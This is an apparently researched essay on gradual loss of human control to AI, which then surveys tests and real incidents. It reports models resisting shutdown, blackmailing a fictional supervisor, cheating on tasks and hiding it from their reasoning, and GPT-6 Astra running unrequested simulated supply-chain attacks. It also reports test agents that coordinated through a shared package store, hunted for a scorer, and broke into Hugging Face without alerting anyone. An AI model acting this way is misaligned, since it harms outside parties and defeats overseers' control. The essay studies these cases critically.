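Suppose a country's national income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. It collects 30, including 18 from wages. If half the workforce strikes for a year, the government loses 9, or 30% of its revenue, not counting the tax it loses on profits that firms miss out on because of the strike.

Then AI systems take over most jobs. National income triples to 300, but wages fall to 30. The government collects 90, but only 9 of that comes from wages. A strike by half the remaining workforce would cost the government 4.5, or 5% of its revenue, and most firms would keep running.

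The government could pay out 30 to replace the lost wages, so that nobody need be poorer, and still have twice its old budget. In material terms this would be a success, but Kulveit and colleagues object that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on their earnings. If a later government cut the payments or postponed an election, citizens would have fewer ways to hold it accountable.

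Automated firms have more ways to influence the government than before. They supply nearly all of its revenue, and they can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Citizens might ask the government to protect them from AI-made propaganda, but that would give officials more power over what people read at a time when officials have less reason to fear the public. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions. An institution can correct the others only while it still answers to people itself.

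Kulveit and colleagues also use this argument to answer the common objection that people would notice the loss of control and stop it. Even if people noticed and most of them agreed to stop it, their means of acting on that agreement could have become weak.

Some states already live on money that their citizens don't earn, typically oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government becomes more independent of its people when it doesn't need their taxes. Untaxed citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal.

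The comparison supports the first step in the argument but little beyond it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Rich democracies would likewise already have elections, courts and parties when AI wealth arrived. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries, and a fully automated state would not, so the comparison with oil could understate the danger. Another difference, which Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss, is that oil stays under the country that owns it, while an AI company can move much of its business abroad. A government that depended on such companies for its income might end up taking orders from them.

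The theory has trouble explaining pensioners. They do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, yet politicians in many democracies court them eagerly because they vote. Votes evidently give people influence even without economic power, as long as governments respect the result. Governments do so partly out of habit and belief, and partly because they know that soldiers and officials might not obey a leader who ignored an election. If this is right, automating the army and the civil service would be more dangerous than losing the tax on wages.

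### Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh

Christiano made a similar argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), which says that AI will probably not go wrong through a malicious system taking its makers by surprise. In the first half of his account, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A hospital that measures its waiting list, for example, can shorten it by treating patients sooner or by making it harder to join. Managers have long been tempted by the second method. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* expresses doubt that this is likely enough to worry about. It summarises the claim as saying that easily measured goals already crowd out others, but that the imbalance would be far greater with machine learning than it is with human institutions. In the second half of Christiano's account, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence,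 which is again an argument about power-seeking.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the computer scientist Christiano explained why people might be unable to undo such changes. By then they would have no other way to get things done, and the system they had built could stop them. Nearly all those doing anything in the world, mostly AI systems, would oppose going back. Without that opposition, people's dependence on the system could make a reversal very difficult but not impossible.

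In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition could lead people to hand over control. He tells several versions of one story. Companies buy software to advise their managers, the software proves better at managing, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading mainly with each other, because dealing with people slows them down. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators who judge companies by what consumers pay see no reason to object. Eventually the companies use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

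In one version, the banks adapt and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. When people finally want to shut the companies down, they cannot do so without a civil war against the firms and everyone who relies on them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the group carries on and the straggler catches up. In his view, reforming a single company would likewise change little, because competition would keep the others on the same course.

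Competition alone does not explain why automated firms would exhaust the oxygen. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and trade just as fast, but it would have a reason to preserve the oxygen they need. Critch's companies do the damage because their real objectives, which training shaped in the early days of the software, no longer match anything people want. His story therefore still depends on misaligned goals, spread across many firms. A milder version does not need misaligned goals. A factory owner gains all the profit from polluting a river and suffers only a small part of the harm, so thousands of well-run firms can together do damage that none of their owners would choose. Governments have dealt with many such problems, but Critch argues that they would be too slow to deal with this one.

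Shareholders may also be less safe than they expect. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that the English landed aristocracy owned most of the important assets before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because power passed to other people, though, this precedent is only about which humans rule.

In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Like Carlsmith's and Häggström's estimates, this is one person's judgment. The stories make the outcome easier to picture, but nobody could calculate its probability from them.

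The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects smaller harms to build up to a breakdown, as Jedlička (2026) describes in *Why do we need social singularity?* These harms are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Each leaves society less able to absorb the next, until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a small precedent. One large sell order set off a wave of selling by automated traders, on which the market had come to depend over several years. Almost $1 trillion of market value vanished and largely returned in under half an hour. Because the market recovered the same day, the crash is better evidence for hidden fragility than for permanent loss.

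Mitelut and colleagues (2023) make the fewest assumptions about faulty machines, because they argue that even AI that does what people ask can deplete human agency. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that institutions could gradually stop serving human interests while every AI system follows its instructions. If that is right, people could still lose control this way even if the problem of misaligned goals were completely solved.

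### Whether people would resist in time

In all these accounts, people see their influence shrinking and do little that works. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds that implausible. He complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one more likely, and leaves out the negative feedback that would slow the process. In his view, they treat technology as the force that drives history and society as passive. He lists several social processes that could divert the gradual loss of control, although most could also speed it up.

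| Process | How it could slow the loss of control | How it could fail or do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they expect AI to do, before it does it | Companies with money at stake promote their own account of the future |
| Mobilisation | Unions, protesters and parties fight the spread of AI | People whose living depends on AI organise to defend it |
| Lock-in | Early laws and design choices restrict what comes later | Early choices make dependence on AI permanent |
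| Differences between countries | Some societies adopt AI slowly and keep people in charge | Competition pushes the slower countries to follow |
| Psychological reactance | People resist a system that seems to restrict their freedom | Others grow attached to AI companions and take their side |

Jedlička supports the second row with historical examples. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees signs of similar resistance now, including hunger strikes against AI companies and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, and he thinks this may help them organise.

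These cases are good evidence that people resist but poor evidence that resistance works, since mechanised weaving and threshing spread anyway. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios could not yet make films without them, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of leverage will disappear.

So the timing of any resistance matters a great deal. Suppose a movement needs at least half of the bargaining power workers have today to win lasting protections. If that power shrinks by 10% a year, the movement has between six and seven years, or about three if it shrinks by 20% a year. Nobody knows the real rates, but a critic has to show that people will resist while they still have something to withhold.

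By that standard, interpretation is the most promising process in the table, because people can act on a prediction without waiting for the harm. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused just by the expectation of superhuman AI. If people believe warnings of disempowerment strongly enough to change course, the warnings will turn out false. Mobilisation could also come in time if it starts in professions that employers still need. Lock-in will favour whichever side writes the early rules. Differences between countries work slowly, but they might preserve at least one working example of an alternative. Reactance seems the least suited to this danger, because people resist when someone takes a freedom away, but in a gradual handover they give it up themselves, usually for something they want.

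The charge that Kulveit and colleagues consider only positive feedback goes a little too far. They propose mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic procedures, and spend much of the paper on why such corrections may fail. Companies would have more reason to evade a rule the more it cost them, and a country that held back alone could lose ground to others. But they don't try to estimate how strong the corrections are compared with the pressures, so they can show only that the corrections might fail. Jedlička doesn't make the comparison either. He concedes that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before any revolt, that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee success with machines cleverer than they are.

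### Software, corporations and the limits of analogy

AI Impacts lists one main counterargument to Grace's steps. People already own software that is far better than they are at particular kinds of work and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, yet owning it has not generally disempowered them. Route planners and chess programs are examples, and a company's payroll system makes more correct decisions in a minute than a clerk could in a week. This evidence, which covers decades and billions of users, counts against the idea that being less capable than software is enough to make people lose control.

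How far this record applies to future AI depends on why past software was harmless. If it was harmless because people own it and can replace it, the same might hold for much better systems. But if it was harmless because every program did a narrow job and left people to decide what the job was for, the record is little guide to systems that could also make that decision. Most existing software fits both explanations, so the record isn't enough to tell which is right. AI agents that plan and carry out whole projects will be a better test, but according to OpenAI's records of its own research, they still fail at most of the longer tasks without human help.

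Corporations are a closer parallel, because they pursue goals of their own and outperform any individual. They have existed for centuries, and people have kept a fair amount of control over them through law, competition and public pressure. But that control has sometimes failed badly. The East India Company started as a trading firm and came to rule large parts of the Indian subcontinent with its own army and taxes. The British government eventually took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion, but this did little for the people who had already lived under the company's rule.

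Dominic Leggett argued in 2021, in a paper that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, that corporations already work against human welfare where the law is weak. They hold many of the legal rights of people without the conscience that restrains a person. But even the worst corporation is made up of people. Employees can refuse, leak documents or resign, and directors can go to prison. The corporate example is therefore reassuring about powerful organisations with humans inside them, but we can't tell from it whether those humans were what kept the organisations governable, which is the claim in dispute.

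The oil states have the same limitation as evidence. Historical cases can show that a mechanism exists, and the oil states show that governments sometimes neglect people they do not need. Such cases can also refute careless generalisations in either direction. But they cannot show how strong the mechanism would be in a society that needed almost nobody, because no such society has ever existed.

### What to watch for

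Kulveit and colleagues accept that their claim needs measurement and suggest what to measure. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and could count how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Cultural measures include how much widely read material machines produce. Political measures include how complex new laws are, what part AI plays in courts and security forces, and whether elections and petitions still change policy.

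High wages would not count against the scenario. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues take from Korinek and Suh (2024), wages rise while AI is spreading and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. While a few tasks still need people, those people become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper. The scenario also predicts general prosperity, so that would not count against it either. Jedlička's position is just as hard to refute by waiting, since he thinks unrest may erupt after years of calm. Testing either view requires more specific evidence than whether times are good or bad.

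Better tests would measure whether people can still reverse a decision. Evidence for the scenario would include governments that tried to restrict a profitable use of AI but had to give up because the economy could not do without it, or strict countries that loosened their rules one after another, as in Critch's story. It would be strong evidence if countries that drew more of their revenue from automated firms became less responsive to voters than similar countries that drew less. A lasting ban on a profitable use of AI would be evidence that the corrections work, especially if the country's rivals kept the technology. So would a fall in labour's share of income that left voters as influential as before.

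An organisation willing to pay for a more direct check could test whether it can still work without AI. A hospital could run one department for a week without its AI systems, as it might rehearse for a power cut. If the staff manage, the hospital can still choose whether to use AI. If they managed five years ago but no longer can, the hospital has lost that choice, even though nobody decided to give it up.

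## Laboratory tests of whether AI models override people

Researchers can run controlled experiments on AI models, which they cannot do with oil states. They give a model a task that conflicts with what people have told it and see which it follows. They know every word the model has received, and they can change one sentence, leave the rest alone and repeat the test hundreds of times. The repetition matters because the same model may act differently from one run to the next.

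*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. A model might be able to disable its off switch but never do it, or might try and fail. The argument that indifferent machines are dangerous needs evidence about propensity, which is harder to measure because a model acts only when prompted, and the prompt may suggest the behaviour the researchers are looking for.

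### High scores by the wrong means

Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing what people intended. In an early example, a program in a boat race drove in circles to hit the same green blocks. It had no access to the rules of the race, so it would be odd to say it broke them.

In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers had language models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the figure for o3 but object that the researchers also counted some unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad, as hacking, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent.

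The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests and published the results in July 2026. AISI calls the behaviour cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains this as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. The Decoder reports the cheating rates for five models, none of which was prompted to cheat.

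| Model | Runs in which it cheated or tried to |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7.8% |

More capable models did not clearly cheat more often. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also found that the models often did not mention cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so a supervisor who relies on that reasoning will miss some cases.

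AISI says that the word "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive. The models did override people in a small way, since they got a result by going past a limit that someone had set. Training that rewards results without checking how the system got them could be enough to explain this, without any hostility or wish to survive.

### The shutdown experiments

When a model defies an order to shut down, several explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

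| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| A drive to survive | The model resists a threat to itself even when no task is at stake |
| Zeal for the task | It stops resisting once it has finished the task |
| Unclear instructions | It complies once someone says which instruction comes first |
| Imitation of stories about AI | It behaves worse in situations that resemble fiction |

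Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the fullest version of the experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

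Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had been instructed to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. The other conditions are more informative. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with the task only reduced that figure to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

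Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025, starting with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away. Even stopping to save its answers counted as a failure. In 1,000 runs without advance instructions about shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time. When it was told to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. It complied in every run when it was also told that shutdown took priority over the maths and that it should comply by continuing to ask for problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under these clearer instructions.

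The DeepMind researchers then tried to provoke a drive to survive. They told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and that a newer model would replace them, but all three still complied in every run. All three also complied every time when the researchers went back to the original instructions and ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers.

These results are strong evidence against a drive to survive, at least in this test. They fit a model that was trying to finish its task when it was unclear which instruction took priority. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original version, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, which also supports this explanation.

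Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. A builder told to leave the site when the alarm sounds would not normally disable the alarm to finish a wall. The instruction to allow a shutdown was about as clear, and Grok 4 usually ignored it. Clearer wording also works only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen, and people who give an agent a long task will not foresee all of them.

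The coffee-fetching robot also had no fear of death and resisted its off switch only because it was intent on its task. The DeepMind results therefore do not undermine the argument from instrumental convergence, but they suggest that the danger is easier to manage than it might have been. Unlike the perfect agents in the theorems on shutdown, these models changed their behaviour when someone added a sentence to their instructions. If a model resists shutdown only because of a task it was given, the people who set the task can tell it that shutdown comes first. That would be harder if the model had a lasting goal of its own that it carried from one task to the next.

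Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too, unless developers intervene. He denies that this tells us much about whether models would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Nothing in Palisade's test would have caused significant harm, and the test was a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. DeepMind's clearer instructions also removed the resistance in the models DeepMind tested.

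Thorstad is right that the test falls far short of a catastrophe. His point about Grok 4 is a little generous, because it holds only when the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, which most people would not think to give, the three most capable models all resisted in nearly every run.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the shutdown tests, a model could resist without hurting anyone. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic built situations in which a model could protect itself or its goal only by doing harm. In the best-known one, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

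Anthropic also tested other companies' models, and models from every major developer in the study did something harmful in at least some runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account, which lists blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in the real use of any company's models.

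The study varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the model faced replacement. In one version, the model had no explicit goal and the emails said that its replacement would have the same goals, so the only remaining motive was to avoid being replaced. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In a different scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a rival firm. Some did so because the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, even when the researchers had told them that nobody was going to replace them. With neither a conflict nor a threat, models almost never leaked the documents.

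The version without a conflict of goals provides the best evidence in any of these experiments for a drive to survive, because a model's pursuit of its task can't easily explain the results. But the models' written reasons were mixed. Some models wrote that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others expressed doubt that the new system really had the same goals, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was essential. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. Models also leaked information when they faced no threat, which shows that this kind of harm doesn't require a drive to survive.

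Imitation is harder to rule out here than in the maths test. The scenario, in which a machine discovers a secret affair and a deadline, resembles the plot of a thriller, and the models have learned from many thrillers. According to Summerfield and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They conclude that the test shows that models can behave this way but provides relatively little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

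The blackmail would harm the supervisor equally whether it came from a drive to survive or from imitating fiction, but the cause matters for predicting future cases. A system that imitates stories should be harmless in ordinary office work and dangerous in a crisis, because stories are usually about crises.

### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, compare this field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that many of Nim's longer "sentences" were just repeated demands for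 food or tickling.

Critics argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, relies too much on striking anecdotes. Many newspapers and research papers have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't.

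Summerfield and colleagues also criticize the lack of controls. In one study of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and it did, as we would expect if models follow instructions. In many other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting aims and treat it as alarming when the model sometimes chooses the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would see that as dangerous to humanity.

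Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about language, such as Anthropic's statement that its models' harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", or the 137 uses of the word "pretending" in another of its papers. They doubt that such words suit a system that can take on any number of characters. They compare it to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster does not tell us how the actor behaves at home.

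Parts of this critique have good answers. Blackmail by models may be rare, but one well-documented case refutes the claim that no model would ever do it. An earlier study, in which a model traded on inside information and hid this from its manager, claimed only to be an "existence proof" of this kind. Some studies did have controls, including Anthropic's versions without a threat or a conflict, and Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge examples of good practice.

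The dessert comparison also overlooks the risk that a model wavering over shutdown may remove the means of correcting it, whereas a model that recommends the wrong dessert can be corrected at the next meal. Like an actor given a real gun, an AI agent with access to a company's email can do harm while playing a part, because the messages it sends are real.

The complaint about language is harder to answer. "The model tried to avoid death" and "the model carried on with the maths" can describe the same run, but only the first suggests that the model would still resist once the maths was finished. When the DeepMind researchers tested this, the models didn't resist.

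### Simulated attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, carried out before the model's public release. The test addresses several of these criticisms because AISI compared models, counted runs and changed the instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. AISI gave the model a security-testing task inside a simulation, so no real system was at risk, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

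Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task. In 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, getting harmful code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. During these attacks, Astra deceived simulated developers with false identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

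AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the task to a list of local components. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified its actions by claiming the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

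The model's intense focus on completing the task explains this behaviour best. A drive to survive doesn't explain it, because nothing in the task threatened the model. Unclear instructions probably contributed at first, since "use your best judgement" doesn't clearly answer a request for permission to attack someone. But Astra sometimes went ahead even after AISI had spelled out the limits, whereas clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance in the shutdown tests. The model may also have been imitating accounts of real attacks, which are common in the text used to train models.

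The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may partly reflect skill as well as propensity. To complete an attack, a model must attempt one and have the skill to finish it, so GPT-5.5's score of zero could reflect restraint or lack of ability. Astra is more skilled. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in a later AISI test, Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

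OpenAI reached a different conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because a model that is safer overall can still do worse in particular situations. OpenAI was describing behaviour across all its alignment tests, while AISI used its knowledge of earlier incidents to test situations where a failure was likely.

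### Training that produces hostile answers

A finding called emergent misalignment complicates the explanations so far, none of which has required malevolence. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had further trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained no opinions about people, yet when asked unrelated questions, the retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave advice that could seriously hurt the person asking.

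When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class, the hostility did not appear. The code was the same, so the flaws alone can't have been responsible. One plausible explanation is that the training strengthened a character the model had already learned from human writing. In that writing, someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is likely to be unpleasant in other ways too.

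Later work is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven, and some questions drew much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which answers would go bad by looking at the model's internal activity before the narrow training. The narrow examples and the unrelated questions also produced similar internal shifts. The researchers tried changing the training schedule, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well while keeping the model's wider behaviour much better.

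Language models did not evolve, but they learn from text written by people, who did, and that text contains plenty of cruelty and ambition. A developer who wants to teach a model only a narrow skill may bring out some of these traits by accident. This weakens the reassurance from Pinker and others that machines have no evolved wish to dominate.

A model's hostile answer to a question about the future of humanity does not establish that the model would work to harm anyone for the sake of it. To show this, researchers would need to give such a model a long task, offer it chances to hurt people that wouldn't help it complete the task, and find that it kept taking them. Without such a result, Hawking's contrast between malice and competence fits most of the laboratory evidence, though developers can't assume that a model has no malice.

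### From the test to ordinary use

The rates in these experiments don't measure how often the behaviour occurs outside them. Suppose a model attacks without permission in 29.2% of situations like the one AISI built. If one real task in 100 resembles that situation, and the model behaves the same way there, it will attack in about 3 tasks in 1,000. If only one in a million does, it will attack in about 3 in 10 million. The laboratory tests supply only the attack rate, not the share of real tasks that resemble the test. Companies' safeguards would also block some of the attempts.

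The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, which AISI calls the main limitation of its Astra results. A model might follow the rules more carefully because its training has linked signs of a test with penalties, or break them more readily because nothing in a simulation is real. Gemini treated the shutdown message as a possible puzzle, which may have made it look more defiant than it would be elsewhere. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it described the situation as a test.

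Researchers have tried to measure this awareness by showing models transcripts and asking which came from tests. The models do better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation, just as a program that can tell photographs of kitchens from photographs of forests has no information about where its own computer is.

Another approach is to make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell from those of real use. The study varied, among other things, how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement, but it still lists models' awareness of testing among its limitations. Ordinary work seldom contains a sharp conflict between a task and an order, so researchers have to insert one to test how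 a model handles it, and the conflict may reveal that the situation is a test.

For these reasons, a good result is as hard to interpret as a bad one. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) made clear that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The card also discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded.

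A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of an exercise. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

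## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This attack had a real victim, unlike the simulated attacks in laboratory tests. Anthropic, AISI and others reported further cases in the following months. These are case reports, based on detailed records of real events but with no control group for comparison.

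### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

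Many of the tasks had no solution, though ExploitGym's developers had not intended this. They estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the chosen flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. One agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal store of software packages, and on the evening of 8 July it left a request for help there. Other agents found the note and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message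 board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score immediately. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to get past the check they expected.

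The agents extended their search to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier tests. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is available to the public. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

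### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to sort the reasons found in the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
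| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Either way, the agents attacked a company for the sake of a test result. OpenAI puts more weight on the attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

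This is the clearest real case so far of harm without malice. Hugging Face suffered a serious intrusion, but the investigators did not report that any agent wanted to hurt the company. Clement Delangue, its chief executive, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* makes clear that he meant OpenAI, not its agents.

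Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, according to records that Wijk and colleagues published in August. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part and called the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, because it would be social engineering (manipulating someone to get into a system). These objections rarely changed what the agents did. Only between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

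Findings about the agents' motives depend on the quality of the records. Wijk and colleagues had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. AISI's earlier tests showed that models often leave cheating out of their written reasoning, but these agents discussed it openly. They seemed to think the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little need to disguise it.

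Wijk and colleagues could not read all this material in six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive towards Hugging Face. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also had no access to the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted.

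The data the agents took is better evidence because it does not depend on what they wrote. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. An attacker who wanted to do damage or sell data would have had much more to choose from.

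The tasks that agents discussed on the board also support the finding. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. We would expect this if agents turned to cheating mainly when they could not succeed honestly.

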